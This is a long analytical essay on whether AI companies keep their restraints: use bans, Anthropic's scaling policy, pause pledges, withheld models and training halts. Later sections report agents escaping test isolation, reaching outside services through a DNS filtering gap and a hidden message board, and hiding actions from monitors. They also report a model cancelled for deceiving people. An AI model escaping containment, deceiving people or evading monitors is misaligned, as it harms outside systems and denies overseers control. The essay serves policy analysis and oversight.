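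Companies that loosened their rules faced light penalties, and those that had made no such bans did best. Microsoft and Amazon had no general ban on military work, so they could sell to the Pentagon throughout this period without reversing a policy. In May 2026 the War Department listed both, along with Google and OpenAI, among eight companies with agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Companies will learn to make fewer promises if observers punish only broken ones.

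### Had the world changed?

The companies have a serious case for removing these bans. When Google wrote its list, military AI mostly meant systems built for a military purpose, like Maven. By 2025 the same model could write a school essay or summarise intelligence reports, so a ban on military customers would have denied them a general tool as well as weapons. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, where drones had transformed the fighting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the February 2025 post, later said that people could no longer take it for granted that "democratic values are going to win out". If he is right, refusing to help democratic armies could do harm.

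Turner replies that accepting all of this doesn't require dropping every limit. A company can supply the military and still refuse particular uses, such as selecting targets without proper human control. Turner drafted 25 pages of rules along these lines and wrote to Hassabis about them. The rules included a review body to advise on contracts and an annual report to staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the rules. Turner sent them the document and says they never gave a verdict.

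The two also disagree about whether the principles changed. Hassabis said in the same interview that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. Turner answers that "One cannot violate a “principle” of “I’ll decide when I see it.”" Hassabis is right that the first item on the 2018 list included that weighing, but the items on weapons and surveillance, which were later removed, had no such exception.

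I find the changed-world argument much more convincing for weapons than for surveillance.

Competition between democracies and dictatorships is a reason to arm the democracies, but it hardly justifies dropping a ban on surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, since people usually criticize dictatorships for such surveillance. Meta's change fits the argument better because it exempted the United States and its allies and kept the ban for everyone else.

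The timing also raises doubts, because Google kept its bans for almost three years after the invasion of Ukraine and removed them 15 days after President Trump's second inauguration. That doesn't prove politics was the reason, since companies take time to rewrite their policies. But the threat from abroad and the rewards for military work grew at the same time, so an outsider can't tell which of them led Google to remove the bans. This would be easier to judge if the 2018 list had named the circumstances in which Google would reconsider. Microsoft did this when it tied its ban to a national law, and anyone can check whether Congress has passed one.

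### Reversals make news

This history can easily make use bans seem less durable than they are, because journalists are more likely to report that a company removed a ban than that it kept one. The effect can be very large. Suppose companies have made 200 bans and removed 20 of them. If journalists write about 80% of the removals (16) and 5% of the 180 bans that companies kept (nine), someone who follows the news hears of 25 bans, 64% of which were removed, compared with 10% of all bans.

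One way around this is to select refusals by when companies made them and then see what happened to them. The three face recognition announcements are a small sample of this kind, because they became famous the week they appeared. None of the three companies has openly withdrawn its refusal, though IBM's means less than it seemed to. The military cases are harder to attribute to unlucky sampling, because Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were the leading American developers with restrictions on military or intelligence work in 2023, and all four had loosened them in some way by early 2025.

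Companies don't publish all of their refusals. In February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after submitting one of the successful proposals. It told the government that it lacked the resources. Tom's Hardware, citing records that Bloomberg had seen, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had removed its published ban on weapons a year earlier. The records don't establish that the review was the reason for the withdrawal, but they suggest that Google still turns down some weapons work and prefers not to tell the customer that it is refusing. Counting only published refusals would miss this one and make Google appear to have abandoned its limits.

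### Bans that have lasted

Companies have not publicly reversed most of the 127 kinds of ban that Klyman catalogued. Many forbid things that are crimes almost everywhere, such as fraud or making sexual images of children. No lawful customer will pay a company to lift those bans, so they have not been tested.

The more useful cases are bans on things that people can legally buy elsewhere. In December 2018 Google said it would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Years later its cloud software could detect a face in a picture but not identify the person, with a narrow exception for celebrities in professional media. Amazon sold the full service throughout. So Google, the company with the best-known reversal, also kept a less famous ban on a service that customers wanted. Microsoft's ban on selling face recognition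 to American police is another example, since firms like Clearview AI were willing to supply them.

Principle alone still seems unlikely to explain the refusals to sell face recognition to police. That market is small for companies the size of Google and Microsoft, and a scandal over a wrongful arrest could easily cost them more than the sales would bring in. Military AI has a much richer buyer, which can also cause problems for a company that refuses to sell.

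Microsoft has at least once enforced a ban against a paying customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, while continuing to work with the Israeli military in other areas. Microsoft gave up some revenue and risked a valuable relationship, which makes this better evidence than any list of refusals. But it acted only after journalists told it what the unit was doing, and the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

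## Promises to pause training that were later weakened

Unlike a use ban, which limits what customers can do with a model, a pause pledge limits the company's own research. Keeping that pledge could cost the company far more than losing a contract, because it might have to stop work on its main product while rivals carry on.

A pledge to pause training has three parts: a capability threshold, a safeguard that the company must have ready before a model reaches it, and a pause if the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic published the first such pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls the structure an if-then commitment. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needs filters that block such help and security that prevents theft of the model. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's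 RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

Ideally, a promise to pause training leads a company to build safeguards in time, so that it never has to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on filters and tighter security to guard against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that its models had definitely crossed the threshold requiring them. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the pledge with pushing it to develop these protections, which it calls ASL-3.

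### How Anthropic's pledge changed

A company can weaken a pledge to pause training by lowering the required safeguard, removing the commitment to stop, or moving the threshold that triggers the pause, and Anthropic has done each of these to some extent.

In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. That is plausible, but some suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it came due.

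The stop went in version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over its use bans. Until then it had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions:

| Before February 2026 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| No training or release without adequate safeguards | Dropped |
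| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security planned for later models, able to stop thieves working for a state | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped, with a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" at a higher threshold |
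| Safeguards specified two levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |

In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models as well as those on sale. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. The newest version on its website (Anthropic, 2026, last updated 2 December) is 3.4, from July, which changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much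 code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but faster work isn't enough to meet the threshold, because code is an input to research and doubling the inputs doesn't necessarily double the progress.

The July revision also settled whether the threshold is crossed when AI help only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by 10 units a year, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. If AI help brings the total back to 10, it has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall rate hasn't risen and the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sound, but it also means that Anthropic can depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

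### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. One of the promises already applies when Anthropic is about to have such a model.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
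| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has the risk contained | Yes, until its own protections are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak protections | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | It will use its "best judgment" |

Even in the first case, the promised delay need last no longer than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed nine months to finish a safeguard, it could resume work at least five months too early without breaking its promise. Anthropic promises nothing in the third case, the most dangerous one, in which a careless rival is close behind. Labs also keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will often lack the evidence that the first two cases require.

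In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause training whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but Anthropic would find it harder to claim later that the policy required it to continue training.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that an unconditional pledge could make the world less safe, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped training while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

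Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company carries on without its safeguard, and 15% if it stops and a careless rival takes the lead. Carrying on is then safer. But a company that stopped would also be giving up a great deal of money to warn everyone, and that might persuade rivals or governments to act. Suppose a general stop would cut the risk to 3%, and call the chance that a lone pause leads to one p:

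risk after a lone pause = 15% − 12% × p

Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that could spur action. Anthropic had once hoped its thresholds would have a similar effect, but by February 2026 it had concluded that Washington cared more about competitiveness than safety. That conclusion was fair at the time, but it looked less secure by September, when the president and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on safety controls.

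The argument also assumes that the company can judge correctly which of its rivals are less careful. OpenAI could use the same reasoning about Anthropic, and if every lab considers itself the responsible one, none will stop. Continuing to train also changes the race itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can pull others towards better practice.

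Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in advance, so there is no case in which pausing alone let a worse developer take the lead. The closest test came in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend and may have contributed to the rise. Investors didn't seem to think that a six-week delay would ruin the company, but their reaction is weak evidence of how they would view an open-ended stop.

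Some of the old requirements might have stopped Anthropic's work indefinitely by making it conditional on safeguards the company could not achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for not doing so, since few outsiders would have noticed.

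### Do costly thresholds go undeclared?

Anthropic also argued, according to Williams and Freund, that the old pledge created a bad incentive. If a company must either add very expensive safeguards or stop once it crosses a threshold, it will be tempted to find that it hasn't crossed the threshold, and this will falsely reassure the public.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. In the same notice, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which it had promised to do for stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold. None of this proves that cost influenced the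 finding, but an outsider can't tell whether it did.

If cost was the problem, Anthropic should have become quicker to declare a crossing once it no longer risked having to stop. Events since then give this mixed support:

- METR, the independent evaluation group, looked back at the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
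- In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold.
- On 6 November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion.
- On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases this on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current ones.

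Anthropic declared the threshold crossed before it thought any existing model had clearly met the test. An outsider with good access might have done so perhaps four months earlier. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so readers cannot tell which judgment is right.

The declaration also appeared in a share prospectus. A company about to sell shares has little reason to hide that AI may soon double its rate of progress, since many investors would welcome the news. Once the declaration no longer required the company to pause training, it became close to a capability claim. The company then had less incentive to stay silent, but it may have gained an incentive to exaggerate.

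Anthropic could instead have kept the promise to pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. This would have addressed the temptation that arises when a company makes that decision itself and would have to stop training if the answer were yes. Under the current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if it both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and heavily redacts the report, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In both cases, Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold.

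### What readers thought they had been promised

Some of the criticism concerned trust more than strategy. Many people had understood the pause pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. But the policy had an escape clause from the start. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version, in October 2024, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the American government to regulate.

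On paper, the change in 2026 was smaller than the headlines suggested. More importantly, the company started with strong safeguards under the old policy and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This shift in the burden of proof matters a good deal when the evidence about rivals is poor.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

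Critics still complained that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing the most capable models, without depending on anyone else. They also objected that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a January 2027 target. The target was specific, and Anthropic compared the system with the results of its public bug bounties, which is more than most companies offer. But Anthropic itself decided that it had met the target.

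Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adding transparency, though some of those pledges already had escape clauses.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has promised to halt development at its Critical level, but the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

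Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It recommends some of its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. This closely resembles Anthropic's split between its own plans and its advice to the industry, which drew strong reactions in 2026.

The framework Meta published the same month has a less obvious weakness. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the test depends on what people could already do without it. The promise therefore becomes harder to trigger as other developers' models become more dangerous. If a competitor had released an equally dangerous model the week before, for example, Meta's model might no longer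 be unique.

OpenAI's clause is the best of these for an outsider because the company must disclose when it uses it. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard without saying so, it would be breaking its own framework, and a leaked document could prove it. Google's wording would allow almost any departure. Anthropic broadened its clause in late 2024, and the others published theirs within about six months. They may have copied Anthropic or just had the same worry about being left behind, so the order of events doesn't show that one company corrupted the rest.

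### "We would stop if everyone stopped"

In 2026 the companies began to endorse slowing down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, had already proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire, but said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, it added that this would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

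OpenAI took a different position that week, saying it wanted "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July more than a thousand employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support work on the tools for a slowdown (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they didn't promise to use them.

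Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lab values a joint stop at 4, a race at 2 and stopping alone at 0. If carrying on while its rival stopped is worth 5, the lab would cheat, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth only 3, the lab would rather stop too.

A lab that says "we would stop if they did" is claiming that training while its rival has stopped is worth 3 to it, less than the 4 it would get from a joint stop. But a lab for which that is worth 5 would say the same, because it also wants its rival to stop. If each lab could quickly detect whether the other was still training, a cheat's rival would start again, and the cheat would end up with about 2 instead of 5. Even a selfish lab would then do better to accept the joint stop. Anthropic's insistence on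 verification is therefore sensible, because verification would make any lab's promise believable. For the same reason, the promise is very weak evidence of which kind of lab is making it.

The pledge also requires no action until its condition is met, and the condition is demanding. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all agreeing would be about 33% for five labs (0.8⁵) and 17% for eight. Anthropic's leader, Amodei, doesn't seem to expect the condition to be met. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is still a kind of pause pledge, but it now depends on what the company believes, which outsiders can't test.

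Support for a slowdown can also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was leading the race when he called for a slowdown, and that a limit that preserved the current order would benefit the leader. Karpf grants that the concern might be genuine. Either motive could lead someone to support the same policy, so the statement doesn't show which was behind it.

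A company's efforts to bring about the condition it set for pausing are better evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan with three steps: outside evaluators with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and had begun working with such evaluators by November. A lab that planned to cheat on a joint pause would be foolish to invite in people who could catch it.

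An escape clause always weakens a refusal as evidence, because the company may use it. But the old unconditional wording had proved little to readers like Williams and Freund, who never expected Anthropic to act on it, and it misled those who did. The current policy is useful to a regulator because it shows that Anthropic does not promise to stop when a careless rival is close behind. The value of a conditional promise depends on who can tell whether its conditions have been met. The company itself judges a condition like "If our competitors are less careful", whereas outsiders can check Microsoft's condition about a national law on face recognition.

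Anthropic has since shown roughly how much its restraint depends on other labs. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Until it does, Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days on its own.

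## Models held back and training runs halted

When a company shelves a finished model or stops a training run, outsiders don't have to guess whether it will follow through, as they do with a written pledge. They still have to work out what the company gave up and why.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage in plausible English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

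By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of ten and that of the largest version already available at 6.72, so by the autumn withholding the full model protected hardly anyone. Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also built their own copy of the full model for about $50,000 in computing.

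The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little because it had no product to sell. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In 2020 OpenAI also kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access over the internet. Keeping weights private was now good business as well as a precaution, which made the motive harder to judge.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude looks much more expensive. The company trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research and didn't release it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* called the delay a costly signal because Anthropic had given up revenue to avoid prompting a rush of careless launches. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was praising a competitor, since she sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

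ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, which gives some idea of what Anthropic may have lost by delaying Claude. But a sacrifice shows only what the company expected to lose, and even OpenAI was surprised by how popular its chatbot became. Most people also couldn't see the delay as a signal at the time, because they learned of it from Anthropic's own account, published in the month it launched Claude. The rush of launches happened anyway, because another company started it. Anthropic was worried about the industry and not about a fault in Claude, so the delay is evidence of its motives but not of how well it understood its model.

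### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". No law or regulator required Anthropic to withhold the model. Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic also said it wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the statement, found the security risks credible.

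On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic had already decided that the model was fit to sell, so the suspension was not a refusal by the company and is not evidence of its restraint.

By 1 September a successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes it as the same model as Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use. The two differ in their safeguards, with Fable declining high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or handing them to other Claude models. Anthropic had therefore gone from withholding a model to releasing one with a filter that refuses certain requests. Outsiders, who could not jailbreak a model they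 had no access to, can try to get past the filter.

### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

When a company withholds a model as too dangerous to sell, it is claiming that the model can do something dangerous. Otherwise, withholding it would protect nobody. The more dangerous the model sounds, the more the company appears to sacrifice by not selling it, and the better the refusal works as advertising.

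Withholding a model also removes the usual check on such claims. When a company sells a model, customers and rivals soon discover whether it is as good as promised. With Mythos Preview, only the selected partners could test this, and they had received early access to a valuable product.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence. The review found a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws by building attacks that work. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

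Anthropic's publicity had emphasised finding new flaws. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* repeats the company's claims that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, including one unnoticed for 27 years. Ho's results therefore support the reason for withholding the model better than they support the most eye-catching claims about it. A tool that turns known flaws into working attacks is a good reason for caution even if it finds few new ones, because many organisations are slow to install fixes.

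In June, iTnews reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in classified American systems, but that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit them immediately (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*).

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, suggests a different sceptical explanation, that Mythos was too expensive to run for everyone when Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand. The post also confirms that several other models could recognise each of nine flaws Mythos had found when pointed directly at it. That doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws unaided, since knowing where to look is much of the work. The explanation about cost is plausible for April, but cost can't have been a lasting obstacle, because Anthropic put a similar model on general sale in June.

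If Anthropic did lack the computing power, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, but credits cost a company less than their face value. The recipients included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which could become large customers. The clearest cash expense was a $4 million donation to open-source security groups.

The advertising objection is therefore strong against treating Mythos as evidence of sacrifice, but much weaker against the claim that the model was dangerous, since an advertisement can be true. How much the delay helped depends on how soon others caught up, and it gave defenders a useful but short head start. Ho estimates that the trend would have reached the same level by about November, and OpenAI judged its own model Astra to be critically dangerous in September.

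Publicity explains a refusal less well when the refusal exposes a fault in the developer's own work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people, a reason unlikely to attract customers. The company's training halts also followed embarrassing failures.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

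OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both developments as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, giving a further reason, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

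The post does not identify who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. If OpenAI followed this process, the people who decided to stop were also responsible for keeping up with competitors.

As work resumed, OpenAI isolated risky tasks more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated systems for more thorough investigation. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

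This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Unlike a two-week delay, that expense continues as long as the company keeps its new rules. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI did not say when its two-week pause had begun, the Shepparton News reported, so outsiders couldn't even check how long it lasted.

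### A pause that nobody announced

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused some training.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that in July Anthropic reported incidents in which its models acted without authorisation during hacking tests. Anthropic then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Some of that training was probably still on hold when Anthropic explained why it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may have meant that a partial stop was different, but a reader in August would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

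Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts while a model is working. Most of the paused training had resumed by September, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

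Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives each company a reason to publicise its pauses. But Anthropic kept quiet about its own for weeks, which doesn't fit a simple publicity stunt.

### Eleven days in September

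On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent in training was doing a search task for which it was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

OpenAI stopped the training run, then extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. It announced this on 25 September and says the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT kept working, so the company lost research time but no existing sales. No government had demanded the halt. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

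OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It barred live internet access from its most advanced training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Brotli flaw is good evidence that the company used the pause for real work, because Brotli's developers published a record of it and released a repaired version.

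OpenAI alone decided to restart training, and it told the public on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review. They had found weaknesses that included a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

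### Good detection or poor prevention?

The number of times a lab halts after an incident depends on how many incidents it has and how many it detects. Suppose one lab has two escapes a year and detects half of them, while another has 20 and detects 5%. If each halts whenever it detects an escape, both halt once and look the same from outside. A third lab that has 20 escapes and detects 90% halts 18 times. It looks the worst of the three, though it has as many escapes as the second lab and detects far more of them.

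Counting halts therefore reveals little, especially when companies don't announce all of them. How a company discovered the problem is more informative. The table uses Forlini's account of the July attack and takes details of the other incidents from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, July disclosures | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
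| What failed | Isolation of an internal hacking test | Isolation of tests run with outside partners | DNS filtering in a training run |
| What the company noticed, and when | Agents shared notes for months on a message board unknown to staff | Found three escapes by reviewing over 141,000 past test runs | Automatic alert within 15 minutes, seen by staff three minutes later |
| What the agents reached | Hugging Face and four other services | Live outside systems, including a public software library | A public chatbot |

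OpenAI's detection improved greatly between July and September, but its prevention was still poor. In August it had described new network controls designed to keep a model off the internet even if one component was compromised. Less than five weeks later, an agent got out through one gap in a filter. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers. The agent had attempted the escape even though its training already penalised this sort of escape, so OpenAI abandoned the run instead of restarting it.

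Anthropic's result is also mixed. It had three escapes in 141,000 runs, about one in 47,000, and two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic searched its old records diligently to find the escapes, but only after the models had reached other people's computers.

The September halt is the better evidence of competence because OpenAI had written down its assumptions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did detect the successful attempt this time. A company that states its assumptions in advance can learn exactly which one failed, and so can outsiders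 if it publishes them.

Three days after announcing the halt, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, were still an aspiration. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. It could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

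The next halt is still hard to predict. On 2 September, 18 days before the agent found the gap in the filter, Steven Adler told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, also thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Models for internal use only

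On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

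A company has good reason to use a model internally while withholding it from customers. It can watch its own staff, limit what the model can reach and switch it off quickly, but it can't supervise millions of customers, some of whom will be criminals.

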